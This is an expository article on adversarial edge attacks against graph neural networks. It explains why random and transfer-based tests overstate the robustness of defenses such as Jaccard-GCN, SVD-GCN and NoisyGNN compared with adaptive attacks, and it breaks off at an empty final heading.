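# Transfer and adaptive attacks on graph neural networks: how weak tests overstate robustness

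## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and measured robustness

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and usually a list of features for each node. It computes each node's prediction from the features of that node and of nearby nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including recommendation, drug discovery and fraud detection.

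Attackers can tamper with the edges that help these networks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit scoring system, where fraudsters can evade the model by faking connections with several high-credit customers. Researchers have responded with dozens of defended networks, but how robust these appear depends heavily on how the tester searched for harmful edges.

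### Node classification and the GCN layer

Most of this research studies node classification on a few small citation graphs. Kipf and Welling (2016) used three of them in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One of these, Cora, has 2,708 papers as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges and seven classes, and each paper has 1,433 features that record its words. The model gets the labels of only 20 papers per class for training, 140 in all, and has to predict the rest.

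The adjacency matrix $A$ stores the edges. Its entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a citation links papers $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of the citations, so the matrix is symmetric and changing one edge changes two entries. A second matrix, $X$, holds the features, one row per paper.

Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), has become the standard undefended GNN, the baseline that a defense ought to beat. One GCN layer computes

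$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the current vector of every node, and in the first layer it is simply $X$. The matrix $\tilde A$ is $A$ with ones added on the diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbor. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of the resulting neighbor counts, $W^{(l)}$ holds trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that sets negative values to zero. For a single node $v$ the formula becomes

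$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)\top}\sum_{u} \frac{h_u^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\right)$$

where $u$ runs over $v$ and its neighbors and $\tilde d_u$ is the neighbor count of $u$, itself included. The layer collects the neighbors' vectors, blends them, multiplies the blend by the weights and applies $\sigma$. The blend is close to an average, though the coefficients need not sum to exactly one. Take a paper with three neighbors, so that its count is 4. A neighbor that also has a count of 4 enters with weight 1/4, while a much-cited neighbor with a count of 100 enters with weight 1/20.

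Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and converted the output into class probabilities, so each prediction draws on nodes up to two steps away. In a comparison in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), using the edges raised accuracy from 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignored them to 79.8% for a two-layer GCN. A network that ignores edges, called the MLP baseline (for "multilayer perceptron"), is also useful in robustness research because no change to the edges can affect it. If an attack lowers a GNN's accuracy below that of the MLP baseline, ignoring the edges would give more accurate predictions.

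### The attack as a maximization

A GCN gains from its edges because papers tend to cite papers on their own subject. An attacker turns the same averaging against the model, by linking a paper to others whose vectors pull it toward a wrong class or by deleting links that hold it in place. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the attacker's problem as

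$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X),\, y\big), \qquad \Phi(A) = \{A' : \|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta\}$$

The attacker looks for the changed graph $A'$ that maximizes the loss of the network $f$, with trained weights $\theta$, against the true classes $y$. The set $\Phi(A)$ contains every graph the attacker may use. $\|A' - A\|_0$ counts the matrix entries that differ, and the budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of edges the attacker may add or delete. The factor of two is there because each edge occupies two entries. Attackers can also alter node features, and *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) treats feature attacks as a separate family, but the vast majority of defenses deal only with edges.

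Every practical attack searches only some of the possible edge changes, because there are too many to try them all. According to Zügner and Günnemann (2019), *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, the number of possible attacks grows roughly as $N^{2\Delta}$ for a graph of $N$ nodes and a budget of $\Delta$ edge changes. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, which gives about 6.7 trillion ways to change two edges. With a budget of 5% of its links, or 271 edges, the number of possible attacks has more than 1,200 digits.

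Timing changes the problem. In an evasion attack the model has finished training on the clean graph, its weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the graph it reads afterwards. In a poisoning attack the changes come before training, so the weights themselves depend on what the attacker did:

$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta'}(A', X),\, y\big)$$

Poisoning is harder for the attacker than evasion, because the attacker must predict the result of a full training run for every candidate graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that poisoning is also the natural problem to consider for a citation graph whose test papers are already present during training (the transductive setting). Evasion matters more in the inductive setting, where the test nodes are new.

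Attacks also differ in their aim. A local attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node. Zügner and colleagues separate direct attacks, which change the target's own edges, from influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes. For example, a fraudster might hijack a few accounts to change how a model classifies an account he doesn't control. Influencer attacks are possible because a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends on nodes up to two steps away. A global attack tries to lower accuracy on the whole test set with a single changed graph. Researchers usually state the budget for a global attack as a share of all edges, and the budget for a local attack as a share of the target's neighbors, so a 70% budget on a node with ten neighbors allows seven changes.

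Zügner and colleagues restricted the attacker further by requiring the changed graph to keep nearly the same distribution of neighbor counts, reasoning that a defender would notice a large shift. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped that condition, noting that it hardly weakens attacks in practice and that neighbor counts are an arbitrary choice among the many properties in which two graphs can differ.

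### What the attacker knows

Jin and colleagues describe the usual three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the graph, the features and the labels. A gray-box attacker lacks the parameters but can use the training labels to train a surrogate model. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but can read the graph and the features and may query the model for its outputs.

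Researchers use these names inconsistently. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker gets confidence scores, gets only the predicted class, or can query the model on some samples but must attack others. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) classifies attacks computed on a stand-in model as black-box. Jin and colleagues classify Nettack, by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, as gray-box, although it is also computed on a stand-in model. To judge a robustness figure, it is more useful to know which model the attacker used to compute the edge changes and whether that model included the defense.

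### Random, transfer and adaptive tests

A random test picks edge changes at random, within the budget, and records what happens to the predictions. Dai and colleagues note that it needs less information than any other attack. Some versions use a little information. For example, the random baseline in the Nettack experiments links the target only to nodes of a different class.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes harmful edges on a surrogate model, usually an undefended GCN, and applies them unchanged to the target model, the model being tested for robustness. In Nettack, the classic example, Zügner and colleagues removed the nonlinear function from a two-layer GCN to simplify it. They then changed one edge or feature at a time, always choosing the change that did the most damage to the simplified model, and trained the target model on the resulting graph.

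In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for the target model with full knowledge of its defense. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written mainly with image classifiers in mind, stress that running existing attacks at their default settings does not meet this standard, because researchers developed and tuned those attacks against earlier defenses. Usage in the graph literature is looser. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, call an attack adaptive when it optimizes directly against the defended model, and they exclude attacks built to get around a defense's core mechanism. A standard attack run on the defended model without tailoring it to the defense is better described as an unmodified white-box attack.

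Researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should give the attacker full knowledge of the defense. Ngo and colleagues think a practical benchmark should not, since in deployment neither side usually has access to the other's model or strategy. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They add that robustness against a fully informed attacker implies robustness against an uninformed one, but not the reverse. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree with Carlini and colleagues about evaluation but concede that transfer attacks matter for security, because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything.

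Much of this disagreement is about which question a test should answer. A transfer test can give a bank some idea of how well outsiders who cannot see its model could attack it. But calling a network robust to five changed edges, without saying who chooses them, is a claim about every possible choice of five edges, and it is true only if the network withstands the worst one.

### Why every attack gives an upper bound

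Write $\text{acc}(A')$ for the model's accuracy on the changed graph $A'$. True robustness at a given budget is the accuracy on the worst graph the attacker may use:

$$R = \min_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \text{acc}(A')$$

Any attack that respects the budget produces a graph in $\Phi(A)$. The accuracy on that graph is at least $R$, the minimum accuracy over the whole set. Measured robustness, the accuracy under the strongest attack tried, is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. Certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget can alter a prediction, give a lower bound.

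The argument holds however the attacker found the edges. They can be chosen at random, with a surrogate model, or with a simplified copy of the defense that omits its awkward parts, as long as the final measurement uses the complete defended model. Results from different attacks can therefore be pooled. For each budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues keep the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks achieved. Because an attack allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, they apply its result to larger budgets too, so the accuracy curve never rises as the budget grows.

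Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable at that budget, but an attack may fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor, and the accuracy figure alone cannot distinguish the two. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. One of the image classifier defenses tested in the paper kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation but 0% under a stronger attack. Weak attacks can also rank defenses in the wrong order. If one network scores 75% and another 70% under the same weak attack, the second may still be more robust, because both scores are only upper bounds.

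Random sampling works well for measuring ordinary accuracy, because the average over a random test set is an unbiased estimate of the average over all data, and a larger sample makes it more precise. But it is a poor way to estimate a minimum. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

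### One node under all three tests

A toy example that can be solved exactly shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose a model classifies a node by the sign of its neighbors' mean score, a simplified version of what a GCN layer does. The target node has four neighbors, each scoring +1, so the mean is +1 and the prediction is positive. The attacker may add edges from the target to two of 1,000 candidate nodes. Of these, 45 have features unlike the target's and score −3, five have features similar to the target's and score −2.5, and the remaining 950 score 0.

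The four existing neighbors contribute a total of +4, and the attacker needs to push that total below zero. Two nodes at −3 bring it to −2, and two at −2.5 bring it to −1. One node at −3 and one at 0 leave it at +1, which is not enough. Both new neighbors must therefore come from the 50 low scorers, and two random edges flip the prediction with probability

$$\frac{50 \times 49}{1{,}000 \times 999} \approx 0.25\%$$

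About 90% of random draws accomplish nothing because they pick two nodes that score 0. A tester who tried a few dozen random pairs would probably conclude that this undefended node is safe, though 1,225 of the 499,500 possible pairs break it.

A defense could delete every edge between dissimilar nodes before the model computes the mean. Jaccard-GCN, one of the defenses that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, uses this idea and removes edges between nodes whose features overlap too little. Its designers were responding to earlier attacks that tended to join dissimilar nodes. In the toy case, the filter removes any edge to the 45 nodes at −3. Only the ten pairs among the five similar nodes can still flip the node, so the chance that a random pair does so falls to about 0.002%.

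A transfer attack also fails. The attacker computes it on the undefended model, where the most damaging choice is to link the target to any two of the nodes at −3. The filter deletes both edges, the mean returns to +1, and the test records a complete success for the defense. An attacker who knows about the filter ignores those 45 candidates and links the target to two of the similar nodes. The total over six neighbors is then −1, so the mean is about −0.17 and the prediction flips.

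The exact calculation shows that the filter does not raise the number of edges an informed attacker needs to flip the node, which is worse for the defense than the single flip suggests. With or without the filter, one added edge can never flip the node, since even a node at −3 leaves a total of +1, but two well-chosen edges can. Measured robustness improves in both the random and transfer tests, but the filter only made the harmful pairs rarer.

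An adaptive attack can still fail. If the five similar nodes scored −1.9, the best remaining pair would leave a total of +0.2, and the filter would protect the node against every choice of two edges, even if the attacker knew about the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter also still has to search for the right edges. With the scores back at −2.5, an attacker who could examine only 100 randomly chosen candidates would find two of the five similar nodes about 8% of the time, and would otherwise report the node as safe.

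## Tests with random changes to the graph

A random test usually averages a model's accuracy over several draws of edge changes. If the drawing procedure produces the graph $A'$ with probability $q(A')$, the test estimates

$$\bar R_q = \sum_{A' \in \Phi(A)} q(A')\,\text{acc}(A')$$

An attacker cares instead about true robustness, $R = \min_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \text{acc}(A')$. An average is never lower than its smallest value, so $R \le \bar R_q$ for every procedure, but the gap can be almost as large as the accuracy. If a model scores 80% on all but one graph in a million and 0% on that one, its average under uniform sampling is 79.99992%.

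The average also depends on $q$, whereas the minimum depends only on which graphs the budget allows. Some researchers choose a $q$ that deletes and adds edges with equal probability, some rewire existing edges, and some only add edges. The same model can therefore get different scores at the same budget.

### Why sampling misses the worst changes

Many attack studies keep only the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 of its 2,708 nodes and about 3.09 million pairs of nodes. A budget of 5% of the edges in that part allows about 253 changes. If 253 pairs are chosen at random, there is about a 98% chance that none of them is in the most damaging set of 253 pairs.

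An attacker doesn't need to find the single worst set. Suppose that 1% of all pairs are harmful and the rest make no difference. A random draw of 253 pairs would contain two or three harmful ones on average, while an informed attacker would choose 253 harmful pairs. Repeating the draw helps little, since even the best of a million draws would probably contain only about 13. In this simplified picture, a random test at a 5% budget measures the effect of two or three harmful changes. The toy node in the previous section survived most random pairs for the same reason.

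A tester who has made the draws could at least report the lowest accuracy among them. This is still an upper bound on $R$, and it is at least as tight as their average.

### Random baselines in the early attack papers

The first attack papers used random changes to show that their own choice of edges mattered. The Nettack paper had a random baseline called RND. *Graph-Fraudster* (2021), a later attack paper that reused RND, describes it as linking the target to a random node whose predicted class differs from the target's. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defenses, made RND easy for later researchers to run by including it among its five local attacks.

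Zügner and Günnemann compared their global poisoning attack, Metattack, with a baseline called DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), which removes random edges within a class and adds random edges between classes. *Adversarial Defense Framework for Graph Neural Network* (2019) applied the same idea to single nodes, called it RAND, and ran it alongside Nettack on 200 targets.

None of these baselines is fully random, because they all use class labels to favor harmful edges. More recent baselines are even less random. For example, L1D-RND by Ngo and colleagues also favors high-degree nodes when it adds edges. If Nettack does more damage than RND, that is strong evidence that its search found edges more harmful than a typical link between classes. Surviving RND is much weaker evidence that a model is robust, because RND doesn't search for the most harmful of those links.

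### The same models under random changes and under attack

The most useful studies run both tests on the same models. *EvenNet* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a network that ignores neighbors at odd distances, on the principle that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. They compared it with three other networks that learn how much weight to give to neighbors at each distance. In the random test, they deleted or added edges with equal probability and trained each model on the result. In the other test, they trained the models on graphs changed by Metattack, with a GCN as its surrogate model. The table gives accuracy on Cora in percent and the size of each change as a share of all edges.

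| Model | Random, 20% | Random, 60% | Metattack, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| pGNN | 83.5 | 77.2 | 72.7 |
| GPRGNN | 82.6 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| EvenNet | 82.4 | 76.0 | 77.7 |
| BernNet | 78.4 | 69.3 | 74.4 |

At 20%, pGNN is the best of the four models under random changes and the worst under Metattack, where it scores almost 11 points lower. Even three times as many random changes harm it less than Metattack does. A researcher with only the random results would have picked the wrong model to withstand this attack. The smaller differences deserve less weight, because Lei and colleagues describe a hyperparameter search for the Metattack runs but not for the random ones. Metattack also used a surrogate model, so attacking the four models directly might lower all their scores further.

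Lei and colleagues explain the difference through homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. On Cora it is 0.81. Metattack lowered it to 0.42 in the training part of the graph but only to 0.70 in the test part, so the models learned from neighborhoods unlike those of the nodes they later had to classify. By a rough calculation, a 20% random change with equal numbers of additions and deletions lowers homophily to about 0.75 in both parts, so the graph becomes slightly noisier but training and test neighborhoods remain similar.

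Random tests can also fail to separate defended models from undefended ones. Lei and colleagues changed 20% of the edges at random in ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation graph. Accuracy was 64.1% for a plain GCN, 64.2% for EvenNet and 64.5% for EGCNGuard, an efficient version of a defense that reduces the influence of suspicious neighbors. These results differ by less than half a percentage point, so they give almost no reason to prefer either defense.

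Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, ran a broader comparison, retraining eight GNNs on each changed graph. On Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.4% when they changed 5% of the edges at random, and to 69.7% under Metattack at the same rate. On Amazon Photo, a graph of products that customers buy together, it fell from 87.0% to 80.4% with random changes and to 74.1% under Metattack. The difference was larger on one of their synthetic graphs, where changing 10% of the edges at random lowered the GCN's accuracy by about 0.3 points and Metattack lowered it by 12.

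Random changes are occasionally a stronger test than an attack. SGC, a GCN without the nonlinear functions between its layers, scored 79.1% on the clean PubMed citation graph, 74.5% after random changes and 80.4% after Metattack. Metattack failed to lower accuracy, so the random changes gave the tighter upper bound on SGC's worst-case accuracy. The random test also takes little compute, so it is worth running alongside the others.

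Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used both kinds of test in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*. Their method, PerturbEmbedding, adds noise to a network's hidden vectors during training. They added up to 30% random edges to Citeseer, another citation graph, and to Chameleon, a graph of linked Wikipedia pages. Separately, they ran Metattack and PGD, an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, at a 5% budget. They conclude that their method improves robustness in both settings, but they report these results only in charts, so the same model's results under each test can't be compared exactly.

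Some of the improvement in the random test may have nothing to do with robustness. Training with random noise raised the GCN's accuracy on the clean Chameleon graph from 64.6% to 67.9%. A model that starts three points higher than another can stay ahead on a damaged graph even if both lose accuracy at the same rate. Yang and colleagues also found random and adversarial training noise about equally useful. Random noise gave the best result in 11 of 21 settings and adversarial noise in 10, but these results were measured on clean graphs.

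### Defenses that inject noise

If random changes during training make a network more stable, they might also protect it from an attacker. *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a defense called NoisyGNN, which adds Gaussian noise to the hidden vectors after a chosen layer during both training and prediction. The remaining layers have to classify nodes from the noisy vectors, which should make them less sensitive to small changes from any source.

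Their theory measures how far an altered graph can move the model's output distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a two-layer GCN with weight matrices $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$, they bound this divergence by

$$\gamma = \frac{2\left(\|W^{(2)}\|\,\|W^{(1)}\|\,\|X\|\,\epsilon\right)^2}{\beta}$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change to the graph and $\beta$ sets the variance of the noise. Doubling $\beta$ halves the bound, and doubling the attacker's budget quadruples it. A large $\beta$ also makes clean predictions less accurate, so the designer can't raise it indefinitely.

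Ennadir and colleagues define robustness as an average over all the graphs within the budget, and argue that robustness on average guarantees robustness in the worst case. In their proof, they wrongly infer that the average risk over the worst graphs cannot be larger than the average over all the allowed graphs, because the worst graphs are a subset. If one graph in a thousand causes a divergence of 10 and the others cause none, the average is 0.01 over all the graphs but 10 over the worst subset.

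The bound does not depend on this step, because its proof limits the divergence for every graph within the budget. But a bound on divergence protects predictions only if it is small. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is at most $\gamma$, no outcome's probability changes by more than $\sqrt{\gamma/2}$. When $\gamma$ is 2 or more, this limit is at least 1, so the bound allows any change in probability.

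A model can survive noise and still fall to an attacker because random noise rarely moves a node's vector far in the direction that changes its class. Ennadir and colleagues used hidden vectors with 16 entries in most experiments. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry has a typical length of $\sqrt{16}\,\sigma = 4\sigma$, but its direction is random. If a node changes class once its vector moves by $3\sigma$ in one particular direction, noise changes the class in only about 0.13% of draws, whereas a deliberate shift of length $4\sigma$ in that direction always does.

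An attacker who changes edges can choose, from thousands of possible neighbors, those that move the vector in the desired direction, though not to any arbitrary point. Averaging over repeated predictions also cancels out noise but doesn't remove the attacker's shift.

In the original experiments, NoisyGCN, the GCN version of the defense, scored 83.2% on clean Cora. At a 10% budget, it scored 80.5% under DICE, 74.5% under Metattack and 73.4% under PGD. DICE, whose changes are mostly random, lowered its score by 2.7 points, while the two optimized attacks lowered it by about nine or ten. NoisyGCN was the best of five GCN defenses under DICE on Cora, but two of the others beat it under Metattack. On PubMed, it scored 73.3% under Metattack, against 84.1% for GNNGuard, a defense that prunes edges.

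This evidence shows that NoisyGCN is competitive with some other defenses and trains quickly, taking 2.4 seconds on PubMed compared with 731 for GNNGuard. But the main comparison has no column for an undefended GCN, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the noise saved. The attacks were also standard, not designed around the noise. A later section covers adaptive attacks on NoisyGNN.

### Errors in data collection

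Random tests are well suited to a different problem. Graphs often contain wrong or missing edges that nobody put there on purpose, for example because a program failed to match some references in a citation database. Tenorio, Rey and Marques (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Network based on Graph Denoising*, list observation errors and mistakes in inferring a graph from data among their reasons for building a robust network, alongside attacks. Their method treats the observed graph $\bar S$ as a damaged copy of an unknown true graph $S$, and looks for the graph and the network weights $\Theta$ together:

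$$\min_{\Theta, S}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\Theta(X \mid S), Y_{\text{train}}\big) + \alpha\|S - \bar S\|_1 + \lambda\|S\|_1$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on the training labels. The second keeps the estimated graph close to the observed one, and the third keeps it sparse. The algorithm alternates between training the weights with the graph fixed and adjusting the graph with the weights fixed.

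Tenorio and colleagues tested it on three small graphs of linked university web pages, averaging over 50 runs. On Cornell and Wisconsin, they rewired a growing share of the links uniformly at random. They report that the method's accuracy on Cornell stayed constant, while the accuracy of the same network without denoising fell. On Texas, they disturbed only the links among a subset of the nodes and gave the method a list of those nodes, which an attacker would be unlikely to provide. Its accuracy again held steady.

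Constant accuracy on these graphs has another possible explanation. In separate experiments on the clean data, Lei and colleagues measured accuracies of 90.2% for an MLP baseline and 74.1% for a GCN on Cornell, and 89.5% and 80.7% on Texas. Edges help so little on these datasets that a network could stay accurate under rewiring by relying on them less. That would protect well against faulty links, but it would not mean that the method had recovered the true graph.

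Accidental errors do not depend on the model's weaknesses, so a test for them should estimate average accuracy. The test still has to imitate the errors that occur in practice. If a database loses 5% of its citations roughly independently, deleting 5% of the edges at random gives a fair estimate of the accuracy to expect. But if it loses every citation to papers in one language, the damage is concentrated in particular neighborhoods, and uniform deletion could badly underestimate it.

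## Tests with attacks built on a surrogate model

An attacker who wants to do better than random changes needs a model to try edges on. A transfer test uses a surrogate for this, usually an undefended GCN, and has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph.
2. Search for the edge changes, within the budget, that do the most damage to the surrogate's predictions.
3. Give the changed graph to the defended model, before training for a poisoning test or after training for an evasion test.
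4. Report the defended model's accuracy.

The defense plays no part in the first two steps. By the time it acts, the attacker has already chosen every edge.

### How Nettack chooses edges

For Nettack, Zügner and colleagues wanted a surrogate simple enough to let them calculate the effect of each edge exactly. Without its nonlinear function, a two-layer GCN reduces to

$$Z' = \text{softmax}\left(\hat A^2 X W\right), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

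where $W$ is a single weight matrix that replaces the two in the original model. After training, $XW$ is a fixed table with one score for each node and class. The surrogate's score for the target node $v_0$ and class $c$, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, is

$$[\hat A^2 XW]_{v_0c} = \sum_u [\hat A^2]_{v_0u}\,[XW]_{uc}$$

This is a weighted sum over the nodes up to two steps away. Changing an edge leaves the table $XW$ alone and alters only the weights $[\hat A^2]_{v_0u}$. The attacker's loss measures how far the best wrong class is ahead of the original class $c_{\text{old}}$:

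$$\mathcal L_s(A) = \max_{c \ne c_{\text{old}}} [\hat A^2 XW]_{v_0c} - [\hat A^2 XW]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}$$

A positive value means the surrogate misclassifies the node. The score of an edge is this loss after adding the edge, or after deleting it if it already exists. Nettack scores every allowed change, makes the one with the highest score, rescores the remaining candidates on the new graph, and repeats until the budget runs out. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of $\hat A^2$ in constant time, which makes scoring so many candidates practical.

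The gradient of the loss is an unreliable alternative for ranking edges because it predicts the effect of a tiny change, whereas an edge goes from 0 to 1 in one step. When Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in the loss, the two often differed in sign. Nettack is greedy and never undoes an early choice, so it can miss a better combination of edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that greedy attacks tend to be weaker for this reason, though a single run at a large budget also gives the attack for every smaller budget.

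Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of five random splits of the data. From the nodes the surrogate had classified correctly, they chose the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and 20 at random. The budget was the node's number of neighbors plus two, so they could make up to five changes when attacking a node with three neighbors. They then trained three kinds of model on the changed graphs. The table gives the percentage of target nodes each model classified correctly on Cora-ML, a collection of machine learning papers, and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs.

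| Model | Cora-ML, clean | Cora-ML, Nettack | PolBlogs, clean | PolBlogs, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90 | 1 | 93 | 6 |
| Column Network | 84 | 17 | 92 | 47 |
| DeepWalk | 82 | 2 | 63 | 6 |

The attack worked almost perfectly on the full GCN, although the surrogate lacked the nonlinear function and had never trained on the changed graph. It also transferred to DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node without using labels or features. Zügner and colleagues described their procedure as a check for transferability, and it was a demanding one. None of the three models had a defense, so a failed attack would have suggested that the attack was too narrow. Later researchers ran the same procedure on defended models and took a failed attack as evidence that the defense worked.

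### How transfer became the usual test

Nettack was convenient for testing new defenses because it needs nothing from the target model, not even gradients. A researcher can run it unchanged and reuse the same attacked graphs for every model in a comparison.

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defenses published at major conferences and in journals. By their classification, 11 try to clean up the graph, 20 change the training and 18 change the architecture. Virtually none of the papers tested its defense with an adaptive attack. The survey discusses two exceptions: SVD-GCN, described below, and Soft-Median-GDC, whose designers ran gradient-based attacks directly on their own model.

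They also found that transfer was so common that papers often did not mention it. Most of the attacked graphs came from Nettack or from Metattack, which also uses a linearized GCN as its surrogate. Other papers stated only that they had used PGD. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that these papers almost certainly ran PGD on an ordinary GCN and transferred the result. PGD can also run on the defended model itself, so a reader who sees only "accuracy under PGD" cannot tell whether the attack was transferred.

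The practice has changed somewhat since then. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), which proposes a defense called ProGAP, labels its three main attacks as non-adaptive and includes a separate adaptive test. *RGDM* (2026), another defense paper, says the usual procedure, which it calls "attack-first-then-defend", is still widely adopted. It follows this procedure in its main experiments, but acknowledges in an appendix that the procedure may not fully reflect an adversary who knows the defense, and adds a test there meant to address this. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, each attack method uses one fixed surrogate, whatever model it attacks.

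### Jaccard-GCN: deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

Many defenses began by studying what an existing attack had done. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks added edges more often than they deleted them and tended to link the target to nodes with different features. In one example, Nettack attacked a Cora-ML paper with three neighbors. It deleted an edge to a paper that shared some words with the target and added edges to two papers that shared none.

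To measure this overlap, Wu and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity of two nodes:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ counts the words that appear in both papers, while $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that appear in only one. Two papers with 20 words each, four of them shared, have a similarity of 4/36, or about 0.11.

Wu and colleagues first trained a GCN that learned a weight for every edge in a graph attacked with Nettack. On the one node they tested, an ordinary GCN predicted the wrong class with 99.8% confidence, while the GCN with learned weights predicted the correct class with 91.2% confidence. The learned weights were low for most edges between dissimilar nodes, so they concluded that they could skip the learning and delete those edges before training. Their defense, now known as Jaccard-GCN, removes every edge between nodes with a similarity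 of zero and then trains an ordinary GCN.

The filter changed accuracy on clean graphs by at most 0.2 percentage points. Under Nettack, a GCN classified one of 40 target nodes correctly on Cora-ML without the filter and 24 with it. On Citeseer, the number rose from one to 31. Wu and colleagues also tried three gradient-based attacks, including one of their own. Across all four attacks and both graphs, the GCN classified at most 5% of the nodes correctly without the filter and between 60% and 82.5% with it.

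They took the similar results as a sign that the attacks all target similar edges and that the defense is, to some degree, "attack-independent." But all four attacks targeted an undefended GCN, so similar edges were to be expected. Their agreement is good evidence about which edges harm a GCN most, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker would choose once those edges were unavailable. The filter also leaves plenty of other edges to choose from, since it removes an edge only when the two papers have no words in common.

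### SVD-GCN: keeping a low-rank version of the graph

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, looked at Nettack's changes through the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Keeping only the $r$ strongest gives the best approximation of rank $r$:

$$A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

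The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ describe the $i$-th pattern, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. Entezari and colleagues compared the singular values before and after an attack and found that mainly the small ones had changed. Their defense, SVD-GCN, therefore trains a GCN on $A_r$ instead of $A$ and treats the feature matrix the same way. Rank 10 worked best of the four ranks they tried.

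They also gave a theoretical argument. If Nettack makes $d + 2$ edge changes to a target with $d$ neighbors, the largest singular value of the matrix of changes is $\sqrt{d+2}$. They reasoned that the approximation will discard the attack if this value is smaller than $\sigma_r$, so only nodes with at least $\sigma_r^2 - 2$ neighbors remain exposed. They estimated that in each of their three graphs, between 0.13% and 0.37% of nodes had a degree of at least $\sigma_{10}^2$.

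This argument is based on the size of the change, but its direction also matters. For example, a matrix with 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere can be approximated by keeping only its strongest pattern, the 10. Adding 2 to the second entry gives 10 and 3, and the approximation discards the change because it still keeps only the 10. If the 2 is added to the first entry instead, the approximation keeps the full 12. Both changes have a singular value of 2, far below 10. An attack can therefore survive if it lines up with the patterns that the defense keeps. Nettack doesn't specifically search for such edges, because its surrogate doesn't use this approximation.

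The table gives the percentage of target nodes that each model classified correctly. An undefended GCN got at most 9% right under Nettack on any of these graphs.

| Graph | GCN, clean | SVD-GCN, clean | SVD-GCN, Nettack | SVD-GCN, LowBlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 83 | 80 | 64 | 31 |
| Cora-ML | 82 | 76 | 59 | 35 |
| PolBlogs | 90 | 84 | 62 | 38 |

Even under Nettack, SVD-GCN's accuracy was 16 to 22 points lower than on the clean graph. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that fewer than one node in 200 was exposed, although Nettack also changed node features, which may account for some of the loss.

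### An early attempt at an adaptive attack

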